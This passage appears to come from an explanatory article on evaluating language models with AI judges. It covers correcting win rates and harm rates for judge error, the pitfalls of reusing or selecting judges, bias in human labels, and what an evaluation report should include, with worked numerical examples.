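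The choice of answers for people to label also matters. Suppose an evaluator reuses an old labelled set in which the model won 70% of comparisons, while the true rate on the new questions is 50%. If the judge is right 80% of the time on both wins and losses, prediction-powered inference gives 58%, because the judge's average error depends on the mix of wins and losses. The error-rate correction gives 50%, the true rate. Lee and colleagues prefer it partly for this reason, despite its lower precision. It has this advantage only if the judge's error rates on wins and losses are the same in both sets.

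Changing the judge also invalidates the measured errors. Usami and colleagues define a judge as a combination of model version, chat template, grading instructions, text-generation settings, the program that reads the verdict, and the software that runs the model, and they treat a change to any of these as a new judge. An evaluator who has AlpacaEval's old verdicts but must use a new judge therefore needs new human labels.

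Trying several judges on the human sample and keeping the best one is a less obvious mistake. The chosen judge's measured error rates will tend to be lower than its true ones, because it was chosen partly through luck. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on separate data, or using a stricter test if that is impossible.

None of these methods can correct errors in the human labels. If 5% of answers are harmful but labellers notice only four fifths of them and raise no false alarms, the corrected rate will settle at 4%. More labels would only narrow the interval around that figure. Crowd workers who favour long answers cause the same problem for win rates, because the correction removes only the part of the judge's length preference that exceeds theirs. Careful experts, clear instructions and several labels per answer can reduce this bias.

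### What to report

An evaluator should first say whether the figure measures the judge's preference or estimates people's preference, and which correction produced it. The evaluator should also report the judge's exact version, prompt and settings. For the human sample, the report should include the number of answers, how the evaluator chose them, who labelled them and which models wrote them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify any calibration they share between models. When comparing two models, evaluators should also report how much the judge's accuracy differs between them.

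Reports should give a judge's sensitivity and false positive rate separately, with intervals. Zhu also recommends breaking both down by checklist item. In Zhu's test of science answers, five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five could remove many of the errors. Zhu groups answers by question when calculating intervals, because answers to the same question tend to produce similar errors. The judge's false positive rate was 10.4%, with a wide interval of 5.5% to 15.5% because the 180 answers came from only 13 questions.

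For open-ended answers, evaluators should also report errors by length, ideally by how much longer or shorter the tested model's answer is than the baseline's. This takes a larger human sample. If 200 labels are split evenly among six groups, wins and losses in each of three length bands, each group has about 33 answers, and an error rate of 20% has a standard error of seven percentage points. With 600 labels, the standard error falls to four points.

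Finally, the interval should include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and the report should say that it does. In the first example, an evaluator could write that the judge preferred the model in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. With error rates of 20% in each direction, measured on 200 randomly chosen comparisons, the corrected win rate is 67%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 76%. If people preferred the model in 67% of those 200 comparisons, the human labels alone would give a narrower interval of about 60% to 73%.
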